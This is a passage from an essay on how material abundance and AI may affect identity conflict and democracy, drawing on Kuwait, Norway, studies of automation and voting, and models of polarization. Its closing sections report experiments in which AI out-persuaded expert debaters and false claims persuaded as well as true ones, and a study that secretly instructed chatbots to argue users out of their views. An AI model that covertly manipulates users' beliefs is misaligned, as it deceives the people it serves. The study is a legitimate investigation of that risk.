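New laws have made it easier to withdraw people's nationality and harder for them to challenge the decision. A December 2024 amendment allowed officials to check descent with DNA tests. Decree-Law 52, published on 13 April 2026, widened the grounds for withdrawal, which now include what an Arab Times summary calls "acts affecting loyalty to the country". It also classes every decision on nationality as an act of sovereignty, which no court may review. People could previously appeal as far as Kuwait's highest court, according to Il Sole 24 Ore.

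In July the government went further and abolished naturalisation through residence or at the state's discretion, according to ADHRB's *Kuwait’s citizenship law overhaul amid mass revocations and growing human rights concerns* (2026). Someone who loses citizenship can also lose their passport, state services and public job, and the state employs four out of five working citizens.

### Why a fixed dividend rewards exclusion

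Suppose a state receives R from oil each year and divides it equally among N citizens, so each gets R/N. If it excludes x of them, the rest get R/(N − x). With $1 million and 100 citizens, each receives $10,000. If the state excludes 20, the remaining 80 receive $12,500 each, although nobody has produced more.

In a state funded by taxes on work, excluding some citizens does not necessarily leave more for the rest. If 100 citizens each pay $10,000 in tax and share the proceeds equally, excluding 20 of them cuts revenue to $800,000, and the other 80 still get $10,000 each. They gain only if the people excluded pay in less than they take out. In a state where nobody pays in, excluding anyone leaves more for the others.

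The IMF's estimates imply that Kuwait's revenue from oil and its sovereign fund was about $111 billion in 2025. Shared equally among citizens, this would be about $71,000 each. Removing one citizen would add about 5 cents to everyone else's share, too little to be a motive. Removing 71,059 would add about $3,400, and removing 300,000 about $17,000. The most important exclusion, that of residents who are not citizens, is much older. If all 5.23 million residents shared the money equally, each would get about $21,000. The actual sums at stake are smaller, since Kuwait saves much of this revenue and does not pay equal dividends.

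Growth does not remove the temptation to exclude some citizens. On the logarithmic scale used earlier for coups, excluding a fifth of them adds 0.22 to the satisfaction of each of the others, whether the dividend is $1,000 or $100,000. The gain would shrink as the dividend grew only if rich people valued extra money even less than that scale implies. A bare majority does best by excluding everyone else: 51 citizens out of 100 could take about $19,600 each instead of $10,000. Voters in Huber's model likewise want to belong to the smallest group that can win, but here the losers also lose their citizenship.

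When a state pays its citizens a dividend, a dispute over who truly belongs can also be a dispute over the size of everyone's share, even if everyone is comfortable.

### Money, identity and royal power

Some Kuwaiti nativists have openly made their argument about money. In 2009 Mohammed al-Juwaihel, the founder of a television channel, accused members of several Bedouin tribes of hiding Saudi nationality to seize the country's wealth. About 5,000 people protested and the government closed the channel, but al-Juwaihel won a seat in parliament in 2012. Opponents of citizenship for the Bidoon likewise say the Bidoon want it only for the benefits.

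The government's statements are mostly about descent. According to New Lines Magazine, the emir prayed in March 2025 that native Kuwaitis would get their country back "free of the impurities that have clung to it". When an interviewer pointed out that the campaign might shrink the population, the interior minister said he did not mind how many people there were if they descended from native Kuwaitis. He also said that women who had lost their citizenship could get their privileges back if their security files were clean. That offer suggests that the government was not mainly trying to save money and may have wanted obedience.

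A former member of parliament told New Lines Magazine that the real target of the revocations was Kuwaiti democracy. After the Iraqi invasion of 1990, the assembly gave political rights to the children of naturalised citizens and later to women, and Bedouins became the main part of the opposition. Now only citizens by origin can vote. The government has also revoked the citizenship of individual critics. The first list of revocations, in March 2024, included the exiled founder of an Islamist party, and GCHR's *Authorities continue to use nationality as a political weapon against dissidents* reports that an academic and online activist lost his citizenship in July 2026.

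An older episode also suggests that power matters more than money. In the 1960s and 1970s Jaber al-Ali al-Sabah, a member of the ruling family, wanted to become crown prince, which required the assembly's approval. To create a loyal bloc of voters, he had large numbers of Bedouins registered as citizens by origin, and the Bedouin share of the electorate rose from 21 percent in 1963 to 45 percent in 1975. Oil revenue was rising at the time, and the ruling family would have kept these people out if its main concern had been the size of the dividend. The present emir has no similar need for votes because the assembly is suspended.

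Royal power therefore seems to best explain the timing of the campaign, and nativism the choice of victims. Oil money makes citizenship so valuable that the threat of losing it can silence people. The campaign grew after elections stopped, so it does not fit the third step of the claim about abundance, in which competing parties harden their demands. Nativists had supporters before 2024, but nobody knows how many Kuwaitis support the campaign now, because people who dislike it are afraid to say so.

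### Norway's older institutions

Norway was a democracy long before it produced oil. Its parliament won control of the government in 1884, nearly all men could vote by 1898, and women gained the same right in 1913. When drillers found a giant oilfield in the North Sea in 1969, the country already had a professional civil service and a tax system that reached almost everyone.

Norway taxes oil companies' profits at 78 percent and owns large stakes in the fields. The money goes into the Government Pension Fund Global, which parliament created in 1990. The finance ministry sets the fund's rules, parliament approves major changes, and a branch of the central bank invests the money, all of it abroad. The managers publish a list of every holding. Since 2001 a budget guideline has limited governments, over time, to spending the fund's expected return after inflation, currently put at 3 percent a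 year. For a fund of $2 trillion, that is $60 billion a year, or roughly $11,000 per resident.

Norway does not pay its oil money directly to citizens. Oil money covers about a quarter of the government's budget, and ordinary taxes cover most of the rest. About 80 percent of Norwegians aged 20 to 64 have jobs. If Norway's government drove its people out of work, it would lose most of its ordinary revenue, whereas Kuwait's government would not.

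Immigration has been a political issue in Norway for almost forty years. The Progress Party started in 1973 as a protest against taxes and took up immigration in the late 1980s. It entered government in 2013 and left in 2020, when its coalition partners agreed to bring home from Syria a woman suspected of joining Islamic State, along with her sick child. In 2025 it won 24 percent of the vote, its best result ever, and came second to Labour. Although Norway's electorate is one of the richest in the world, the campaign was largely about the cost of living and a wealth tax. There was also a dispute about values, over the fund's investments in Israeli companies.

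In July 2011 a far-right terrorist killed 77 people, most of them at a Labour youth camp, and said he was defending Norway against Islam and multiculturalism. It was the worst violence in the country since the Second World War. Elections went ahead two months later, and no major party tried to excuse the attack. In a twelve-country comparison by Boxell and colleagues, hostility between Norwegian partisans declined gradually over the long run and hardly changed after 2000.

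Norway also has a financial reason to exclude people, but a weaker one. In 2011 a commission led by the sociologist Grete Brochmann reported on whether the welfare state could afford continued immigration. Its main concern was low employment among some groups of immigrants, who would receive more than they paid in. Norway can address that concern by helping immigrants find work, but a newcomer's work would not enlarge a fixed dividend.

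Norway has also become more generous toward the Sami, the indigenous people of the far north. From the mid-nineteenth century, when Norway was fairly poor, its schools tried to stamp out the Sami languages. The Sami got their own elected assembly in 1989, and their language became official in several northern districts in the 1990s. Great wealth did not stop Norwegians from giving a minority language official status, though oil was not the reason they did so.

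### Whether oil harms democracy

Two countries are too few to establish how oil affects politics. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, after accounting for income, religion and region. He suggested three reasons: governments with oil income can tax little and spend freely on supporters, they can afford strong security forces, and oil-based growth does less to spread education and skilled work, which tend to make people demand a say in government.

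Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They argued that Kuwait and Denmark differ in far more than oil, and that many oil states had autocratic rulers before anyone drilled there. Using data going back as far as 1800, they tested whether growing reliance on oil and minerals made countries less democratic than they would otherwise have been. They found no lasting harm to democracy and, in some tests, a slight benefit.

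Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014), using the same data. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in poorer countries, so dictators had little oil money to spend. Then governments nationalised the industry and prices soared. Andersen and Ross found that from then on, oil made dictatorships less likely to become democracies.

The dispute has since narrowed but not ended. There is fairly strong evidence that oil has helped dictators survive since the 1970s, but much weaker evidence that it brings down established democracies. Thad Dunning argued in *Crude Democracy* (2008) that oil can even protect democracy in very unequal countries, because a government with oil money has less need to tax the rich, who then have less reason to back a coup. Venezuela partly fits this argument. Its oil-funded democracy survived from 1958 while military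 governments took over most of South America, but it decayed after Hugo Chávez became president in 1999 and used oil money to build his own power. Menaldo later argued that weak states come to depend on oil because they cannot collect other taxes. If he is right, the ability to collect taxes may protect a country more than having no oil would.

### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply the oil analogy to AI in The Intelligence Curse, a 2025 essay series. They argue that governments and companies treat people well largely because they need them. A modern state needs educated workers to pay taxes and soldiers to defend it, so citizens can bargain for schools, rights and a vote. If AI does the work, the powerful can live on the output of machines, as an emir lives on oil income, and have little reason to invest in anyone else.

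They support this with older history. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of charioteers could have bronze weapons, and that elite ruled. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many foot soldiers, and power spread more widely. They grant that culture and institutions can resist such pressures, but expect incentives to outweigh them in the long run.

They also argue against relying on abundance to make all this harmless. People might live comfortably without any power, but greed and competition between states continue however wealthy people become, so nobody should rely on an arrangement in which they have no power. This danger differs from the one in the four steps because it doesn't require voters to hate anyone. But the two are connected. If most citizens contribute nothing to revenue, each of them costs the others money, and a leader who wants to exclude a minority can offer the majority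 a larger dividend.

Drago and Laine treat the harm done by oil as established, which gives too little weight to Haber and Menaldo. Research since then supports a narrower warning, that income from AI could make existing dictatorships last longer. The oil record is more encouraging for old democracies.

Like oil income, AI income would require few workers and flow through a small number of companies, so whoever controls those companies could easily collect it. But governments usually own their oilfields, which cannot move. AI companies are mostly private, and the leading ones are based in a handful of countries, so most governments would have to tax profits that companies could shift elsewhere, and might end up with much less money than Kuwait has. Oil exporters also sell mainly to foreigners, whereas AI companies sell to households and businesses at home, which have some influence as customers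 as long as they have money to spend.

Norway is only partly reassuring, because its citizens kept working and paying taxes after oil income began. Kuwait's citizens contribute little to government revenue, but they never had the power to replace their government. No long-established democracy has yet had an economy that could run without most of its people.

Even Kuwait's rulers have sometimes needed their people. After Iraqi troops drove them out in 1990, leading members of the ruling family concluded that a more open parliament would strengthen their standing abroad and their legitimacy in any future crisis. They restored the parliament in 1992. A ruler with an army of machines would have less reason to make that concession.

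## Job fears and the politics of AI so far

Norwegians kept their jobs after oil money arrived, and most Kuwaiti citizens got theirs from the state. AI may instead take people's jobs before governments have arranged another way to support them. The claim about abundance begins with AI making most people materially secure. Job losses would delay that step and create the insecurity that the rival view blames for identity conflict. Industrial robots have already replaced workers in growing economies, so they offer a historical test of the rival view.

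### Robots and the radical right

*Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) examines whether voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015 were more likely to support radical-right parties if robots could do their work. These parties combine nationalism with opposition to immigration.

A voter's current job is a poor guide to this. A welder who lost his job to a robot and now guards a supermarket would seem safe from robots, although they have already changed his life. Anelli and his co-authors therefore estimated which jobs each person would probably have held before robots spread, based on characteristics such as education and on the local labour market. Their measure of exposure, E, is roughly

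E = R × Σ pⱼaⱼ

Here pⱼ is the person's estimated chance of working in occupation j before automation, aⱼ is how easily machines can do that occupation's work, and R is how fast the person's country was adopting robots at the time.

A man who left school early in a region full of car plants might have a 50 percent chance of assembly work, with an automatability score of 0.8, and a 50 percent chance of work that scores 0.2, which gives a sum of 0.5. A graduate in the same town, with a 10 percent chance of assembly work and a 90 percent chance of the work that scores 0.2, has a sum of 0.26. If R is 2, their exposures are 1.0 and 0.52. A comparison between regions would miss this difference, because robots create winners and losers in the same place.

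According to a summary from Bocconi University, people at the 75th percentile of exposure were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than people at the 25th. Average support was about 5 percent, so this is roughly the difference between 3 and 7 percent. In northern France in 2002, where exposure was especially uneven, the gap between the most and least exposed people reached 6.5 points. Even so, the great majority of exposed workers did not vote for these parties.

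Robot adoption and voting might both result from something else, such as the state of a country's economy. *We Were the Robots* (2019), an earlier version of the research, dealt with this by predicting each country's robot adoption from the pace in other countries, which its own politics could hardly influence. It also found the rightward shift in official results from electoral districts. In the 2021 version, the link remained after the economists accounted for hostility to immigrants, fear of losing status, cultural traditionalism and globalization. Some of those attitudes may themselves result from losing a secure job, so the adjusted estimate could be too low.

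Workers with greater exposure were also less likely to have permanent contracts, less satisfied with democracy, and less confident that they could influence politics. This is only weak evidence for the fourth step, because people can be dissatisfied with how democracy works without being willing to break its rules.

Piero Stanig told PsyPost that automation is one cause among many. He suspected that distressed workers turned to the right partly because unions had declined. A union might have told them to blame their employers, whereas a radical-right party tells them to blame immigrants. If Stanig is right, economic insecurity became identity conflict partly because radical-right parties had replaced unions in explaining it to workers.

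Later research emphasizes social status more than poverty. Equitable Growth's *Threats to social status and support for far right political parties* (2025) reviews evidence that the core supporters of far-right parties are people who feel they have something to lose, not necessarily those at the bottom. *Downward Mobility and Far-Right Party Support* (2025) compares people's occupations with their parents' in eleven western European countries from 2002 to 2020, and reports broad evidence of a link between falling below one's parents' class and supporting the far right. Its method separates the effect of the fall from the effects of the class people started in and the class they ended up in, because a miner's son who works in a warehouse may vote differently from a doctor's son who does.

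A guaranteed income would therefore solve only part of the problem. It could pay the welder's rent, but he would still have lost a skilled trade.

### Growth without jobs

The robots of those years replaced a limited number of workers while output grew. In *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (2026), Stanford political scientist Andy Hall considers what would happen if AI did this on a much larger scale. He starts from a warning by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that within five years AI could eliminate half of all junior office jobs and leave 10 to 20 percent of workers unemployed.

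In an ordinary recession, output falls along with employment, and many rich people lose money too. Hall thinks the New Deal was possible partly because the Depression had hurt the financial elite as well as farmers and the unemployed. Under jobless prosperity, the owners of AI would get much richer while other people lost their jobs. Voters would be "furious about being shut out of a booming" economy. The nearest precedent Hall can find is the Industrial Revolution, when political institutions took most of a century to adjust and there were several revolutions and near-revolutions during that time.

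Hall distinguishes anxiety from backlash, which he takes to include demands for specific, punitive policies. Writing in May 2026, he saw plenty of anxiety but no backlash. In a Fox News poll the month before, at most 1 percent of Americans named AI as the country's most important issue. State bills on AI and work were modest, and mostly limited how employers could use AI to monitor, hire or fire people.

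Hall predicts that a real backlash will start if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and people have a clear story that AI is to blame. He calls the number arbitrary, but it has some basis. Recent estimates suggest that each extra point of unemployment lowers the vote share of the president's party by about one point. A two-point drop in vote share would have been enough to make Donald Trump lose in 2024. But the estimates come from periods when unemployment rose as growth slowed, and nobody knows whether voters would be more forgiving or less forgiving in a boom.

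The effect could reach well beyond people who lose their jobs. Hall cites the economist George Stigler, who pointed out in 1973 that recessions change far more votes than the newly unemployed could cast. Later research by Stephen Ansolabehere and colleagues suggests that people judge the economy by what happens to others like themselves. A plumber whose daughter can't find a first job after university may vote differently even if he has more work than ever.

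The unemployment rate may be the wrong measure to watch, though, because it leaves out people who aren't looking for work. Hall cites a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which economists expected unemployment of only 6 percent in 2030 and 2050 even if AI advanced rapidly. They expected a larger change in the share of adults who have or are looking for a job, with forecasts for 2050 ranging from roughly 45 to 65 percent. If that share fell from 62 to 55 percent, the proportion of adults with jobs would fall from about 59 to 52 percent even if unemployment stayed at 5 percent.

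### Young workers and data centers

So far, the losses have appeared mainly among people starting their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread displacement across the economy. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed work. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

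It is less certain that AI caused this. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. Leigh (2026), in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*, cites Danish and Australian studies that find little sign of AI's influence. Hall adds that unemployment among recent American graduates rose above the rate for all workers in late 2018, four years before ChatGPT. That earlier rise suggests AI is not behind all of graduates' troubles, but it does not explain why the gap between occupations more and less exposed to AI has kept widening since August 2025.

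A slowdown in hiring is also harder to organise around than a factory closure. It leaves no group of dismissed workers in one place, and applicants who get no reply rarely know whether AI has taken the job.

Data centers, the buildings that house AI's computers, have given people a more visible target. On 3 November 2026, voters opposed them in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject. CNBC counted 41 measures to restrict construction, spread across ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

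Hall's forecast needs some revision because these votes were concrete demands and came without mass unemployment. In May, Hall had also seen no sign that Senator Bernie Sanders had concrete proposals, but in September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development (*Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, Reason, 2026).

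But the local votes may have had little to do with job fears. Opponents of data centers complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. Hall finds merit in the writer Matthew Yglesias's argument that much of this opposition is ordinary reluctance to have a large building nearby. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The betrayal behind the data-center backlash*, instead connects it to class, arguing that AI has so far rewarded people who were already ahead. Someone can hold both objections, and a vote on whether to allow a building doesn't show which one mattered.

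For the question of identity conflict, the content of these complaints matters more than their cause. Electricity bills, water and jobs are material concerns, which voters can settle by bargaining. A town might accept a data center in return for cheaper power, but a community whose language has lost its official status might refuse any payment.

### The owners and everyone else

Leigh, an economist and Australian politician, explains how AI could narrow pay gaps and still make a country more unequal. In a study of more than 5,000 customer-support workers, an AI assistant raised productivity by 15 percent overall and by about 30 percent among less experienced and less skilled workers. In a separate experiment, access to AI closed about three-quarters of the productivity gap between more and less educated workers. But automation also raises the return on wealth, and most people own very little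 wealth.

In *The End of Upward Mobility*, Branko Milanović and Nils Gilman (2026) describe who owns capital now. Milanović, an economist who studies inequality, uses the word *homoploutia* for being rich in both wages and capital. About 3 percent of Americans are in the top tenth for wages, capital income, and total income. If wages and capital income were unrelated, only about 1 percent would be in the top tenth for both. The overlap has grown since the early 1980s, as inequality rose and children became less likely to out-earn their parents.

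These people are unusually financially secure. According to *La classe dominante ai tempi dell’intelligenza artificiale* (2026), the Italian edition of the essay, they receive an average of $20,548 per person a year from capital alone, or more than $80,000 for a family of four. They still have their salaries if the stock market falls and their investments if they lose their jobs. About 60 percent of American households have negligible income from capital.

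Milanović and Gilman expect AI to end the arrangement in which the same people hold the best jobs and much of the financial wealth. A young lawyer without rich parents can now save part of a high salary and become an owner. If AI drives down her pay, she can no longer do this, while a colleague who inherited shares still receives income from them and may gain from the companies that replaced both lawyers. People would then compete for a position they could no longer earn through effort. This would be a harsher form of Fred Hirsch's problem of positional goods, because it would limit who can compete as well as how many can win.

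In *Sketching the new dysto-utopian world with massive presence of artificial intelligence*, Milanović goes further and imagines a society of four classes. A few thousand extraordinarily rich people are at the top, followed by people who are rich in both wages and capital, then a large class of service workers who live in fear of being replaced, and finally a "surplus population" that nobody will employ. Milanović thinks this last group would cause political trouble if it reached 15 or 20 percent of the labour force, even with a guaranteed income. Its members would have time to plot, and some of the very rich might lead them against rivals, as ambitious aristocrats did in the last years of the Roman republic.

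If this is right, the richest societies could become more turbulent than poorer ones, contrary to the record of democratic survival since 1950. Milanović suggests that wealth brought stability in the twentieth century because industrial economies created a large middle class. Rich countries without one lack that protection. The idea is plausible, but the argument about idleness is weaker. The sociologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied the Austrian village of Marienthal after its factory closed around 1930 and found that most of the unemployed became resigned. They borrowed fewer library books and took less part in politics, though they had far more time for both.

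The anthropologist Peter Turchin expects more resistance from people with advanced degrees. In *When A.I. Comes for the Elites*, he argues that AI threatens this group, which has the skills and connections to organise against a government. Displaced factory workers mostly lacked these and could do little more than vote for populists. Turchin names a surplus of highly educated young people as the main force behind revolutions from 1848 to the Arab Spring. This overstates their role in 1848, when revolution followed years of bad harvests and high food prices, but educated leaders did matter.

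Nobody knows how graduates displaced by AI would vote. *Technological vulnerability among the higher educated* (2025) notes that research on automation and politics has mostly covered people with low or middling skills. In that research, graduates gained from new technology and supported mainstream parties. If those parties depended on graduates doing well, they could lose some of their most reliable voters because of AI. Since AI seems to help less educated workers most, graduates could lose their lead over others before they lost their income.

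The concentration of wealth could also damage democracy without any identity conflict. In *AI's economic peril to democracy*, Bell and Korinek (2024) describe a loop in which inequality weakens democracy by giving the rich more influence and making everyone else more discontented, and a weaker democracy then does less to reduce inequality. They warn that a sudden loss of jobs to AI could speed up this loop and leave ordinary citizens with permanently less say.

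How far such a loop runs depends on how strongly each part affects the next. Suppose AI raises inequality by 10 points on some scale, and each rise weakens redistribution enough to cause a further rise half as large. The total is 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on, which approaches 20. If each further rise is 80 percent as large as the last, the total approaches 50. Inequality keeps growing until something outside the loop stops it only if each rise is at least as large as the one before. Nobody has measured these effects well enough to say which case applies, and the studies of partisan hostility found only a weak link between that hostility and inequality.

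In *Tearing at the Seams?*, Von Knebel (2026) reviewed explanations for the rise of modern democracy and concluded that large-scale automation of work and rising inequality are the main threats to it. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) adds that technology companies have more reason to seek influence over their regulators now that they have invested huge sums in computing.

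### Whether AI is becoming a partisan issue

If Americans came to associate support for AI with one party and opposition with the other, job fears could add to the partisan hostility that has grown since 1978. By late 2026 this had mostly not happened. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll published on 8 October, found that 64 percent of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties. Another 27 percent thought the pace was about right, and 8 percent thought it was too slow. About eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control.

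Most Republicans think AI is moving too fast, even though Trump has opposed slowing it down for fear that China would gain an advantage. This suggests that people don't simply take their opinions on AI from their party. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 67 percent of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, but that few thought either party had an advantage on the subject.

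For now, then, AI is a cross-cutting division. A Republican truck driver who expects self-driving trucks to take his job has the same interest as a Democratic programmer who is losing work to a chatbot. In the model of party competition used for Ceylon, shared interests like this allow an alliance across groups to defeat a party that appeals to only one group.

The agreement may not survive detailed proposals. Hall found that the parties' supporters diverge when pollsters ask about specific economic rules, with Democrats wanting more intervention. In state legislatures, Democrats' bills mostly restrict surveillance and automated decisions at work, while Republicans' bills tend to call for data collection and workforce planning. So far these are familiar disagreements about how much government should regulate business. In the comparison of twenty Western countries, partisan hostility rose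 when party leaders moved apart on cultural issues, but not when they moved apart on economic ones.

AI could still become a cultural issue if one party's supporters lost much more from it than the other's. In an interview Hall quotes, Alex Karp, the chief executive of the software company Palantir, said AI reduces the economic power of "humanities-trained, largely Democratic voters" and increases that of working-class voters with vocational training, many of them men. Anthropic's usage data offer some support, since programmers and customer-service workers are among the most exposed, while cooks and mechanics are hardly exposed. A politician could present such losses as a deserved defeat for the other side, which would turn an economic change into a dispute over which kind of person the country respects.

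But forecasts of who will lose out are unreliable. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* compares several and finds they differ widely. Hall notes that a complex office job combines many tasks, and AI may do some of them badly, so employers might automate simpler jobs first even if AI is less suited to those jobs.

Opinion is also still unsettled. The same paper finds that many people fear for their own jobs while a majority is optimistic about AI's overall effect, and that answers vary with the wording of the question. The most important unknown is how much AI affects people's votes. Someone who tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast may vote on the price of groceries, as most Americans probably still do.

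### Transition and settled abundance

In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) distinguish two problems. If new kinds of skilled work replace the old, governments have to help people through the change, but if machines strip human expertise of its economic value, governments have to keep democracy stable without a labour market that spreads income widely. They do not expect AI to end scarcity in either case, but it could end the scarcity of labour, which gives most adults something to sell. They call this result "intolerable abundance", a phrase borrowed from Herbert Simon.

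A country could therefore spend years with a booming economy and insecure people before it reached the abundance the claim assumes, if it ever did. Politics in those years should look more like what the robot studies found than like the culture wars of comfortable people, and generous, dependable support should calm it. Massimo Anelli's co-author Italo Colantone was fairly hopeful about this, because firms that adopt robots tend to prosper and could pay for such support. Inglehart and Norris also recommended redistribution.

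If the claim is right, identity conflict would grow under settled abundance even among people who had been secure for decades, and more money would not calm it. Anger at AI in 2026 cannot confirm that prediction, because the people who are angry now still depend on wages.

The transition could also determine what comes after. Hall warns that angry voters may stop the boom before they benefit from it. Or a small group of owners may gain enough power to refuse to share its benefits, in which case most people would never become secure.

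Even if governments did share the gains, the effects of the transition could last for decades. If Inglehart is right that people form their basic values early, children who watch their parents lose their jobs in the 2030s may remain anxious about money and wary of outsiders long after the reasons for both worries are gone. A child who is ten in 2035 will be 65 in 2090, so these attitudes could still affect elections then.

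## AI persuasion and the incentives of political leaders

Voters' attitudes also depend on what politicians tell them, and AI is making political argument very cheap to produce. Even if AI makes no one richer, this could affect the third step of the claim, in which parties harden their demands. In the outbidding model used for Ceylon, voters' wishes are fixed and parties compete by promising to fulfill them. If persuasion became cheap enough, a leader could change those wishes instead.

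### Why a leader might want a divided public

*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models a leader who needs majority support to carry out a policy and can shift public opinion at a cost. There are two possible policies, such as closing a border and opening it. The share of the public that supports the first policy, p, carries over from one period to the next. The cost of shifting p, c, rises faster than the distance, so moving opinion 20 points costs more than twice as much as moving it 10. The leader gains H in each period when her preferred policy is in force, and nothing otherwise. Her preference can change with circumstances, and she doesn't know which policy she will want next. If the public splits exactly in half, she can choose either policy.

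Suppose that getting her way for a year is worth 100 to a president, and that moving opinion by d percentage points costs d²/4. This year she wants the border closed, and 62 percent of the public agree, so she can act without persuading anyone. There is an even chance that next year she will want it open. She would then have to lower support for closure by 12 points, to 50 percent, which would cost 36. If she waits, her expected cost is half of that, or 18. If she lowers support by 4 points now, she pays 4 for certain and has an even chance of paying 16 for the other 8 points, for an expected cost of 12. She therefore spends money to weaken support for a policy while she is carrying it out.

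Kunievsky proves that a single leader in this model never moves opinion away from an even split. Over many periods, opinion tends to drift toward 50 percent and stays there once it arrives, because the leader can then win a majority for either side with very little persuasion.

Cheaper persuasion speeds up the drift by making it worthwhile to reverse larger majorities. If 80 percent of the public wanted the border closed, reversing that majority would take a 30-point move and cost the president 225, far more than the policy is worth. Spreading the work over two years would not save enough, so she would leave opinion alone. If AI cut the cost of persuasion to a fifth, the same move would cost 45. Her best plan would then be to move opinion 10 points now for 5 and, if she changes her mind, the other 20 points next year for 20. The expected cost of this plan is 15, compared with 22.5 if she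 waits until next year to start.

A rival can reverse this incentive and lead the president to make the public more united. Suppose the cost is back at its original level, support for closure is at 62 percent, and a rival who always wants the opposite of what the president wants will take office next year. The rival could overturn the majority at a cost of 36 and gain 100, so the president would get nothing she wanted next year. If she first raises support to 70 percent, overturning the majority would cost the rival 100, the same as the gain, and the rival leaves it alone. Raising support costs the president 16 and gives her an even chance that she will still want the locked-in policy next year, which is worth 50 to her.

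Cheap persuasion makes it harder to lock in a policy this way. If persuasion cost a fifth as much, the rival would be willing to pay for a shift of almost 45 points. To prevent that, the president would have to raise support to about 95 percent, which would cost about 54, more than the expected gain of 50. In Kunievsky's simulations of a longer contest, large majorities can last when persuasion is expensive, but when it is cheap, neither leader can deter the other and opinion moves toward an even split.

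An even split is different from identity conflict. By Kunievsky's measure, a country that divides equally over daylight saving time is as polarized as it can be on that issue, though he notes that other researchers use "polarization" to mean hostility between groups. Leaders may even have a reason to avoid hostility. Kunievsky's model assumes that the cost of persuasion depends on how many people have to change their minds, not on how strongly they feel. In reality, people who believe their way of life is at stake are very hard to persuade, so a president who wants to be able to reverse her policies would prefer a public that is divided but doesn't care much. The politicians who promised to make Sinhala the only official language didn't plan to reverse that policy, so they had less to lose by making their supporters feel strongly about it.

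### AI against champion debaters

The model assumes that AI will make persuasion cheaper, and experiments have begun to show how far that is true. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle et al., 2024) reviewed the early trials and concluded that language models could write messages roughly as persuasive as those written by people. By 2026, AI had beaten some of the world's best human debaters.

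*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes with a human or an AI, without knowing which, and then rated their agreement again. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a non-political chat, and how much further AI moved it.

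| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

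AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and his co-authors made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than the coached humans. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, but false claims worked about as well as true ones, and people could barely tell when their partner was making things up.

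In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus after a conversation about the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise funds for the charity increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and AI increased it by about 21 pence.

Most of the change in opinion had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. This weakens the case for a leader to shift opinion in advance, because in Kunievsky's model opinion stays where the leader puts it. If only 14 percent of a shift lasted until the following year, as in this experiment, the president who moved opinion 4 points early would face an expected cost of about 20, compared with 18 if she waited until she needed a majority.

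### Eight weeks of covert argument

People in these experiments also knew they were there to discuss the assigned topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion on people who were using a chatbot for other purposes. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some users' chatbots to argue against the user's view of a universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Other users had an ordinary chatbot for all eight weeks, and some of them then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

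Eight weeks of covert argument changed support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, a change too small to distinguish from zero. A finer scale that combined three questions did show a very small effect. The one open conversation changed support by 21 points.

The covert chatbot rarely had an opportunity to argue its position on a basic income. After five weeks, only a third of its users had seen it mention the subject, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page. By the end, 40 percent of its users had still never seen it mention a basic income. Users who had more conversations in which the subject came up were no more persuaded than those who had fewer, perhaps because a passing remark is much less persuasive than a sustained argument. Users of the covert chatbot still found it slightly more biased than others found theirs, and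 were less willing to keep using it.

A company could go further than this by training a model to persuade, or by making it argue more forcefully at greater risk of discovery. But it might have even fewer chances to persuade people on identity issues than on economic ones. Economic problems came up in 1.8 percent of conversations on the platform, immigration in 0.3 percent and abortion in 0.04 percent.

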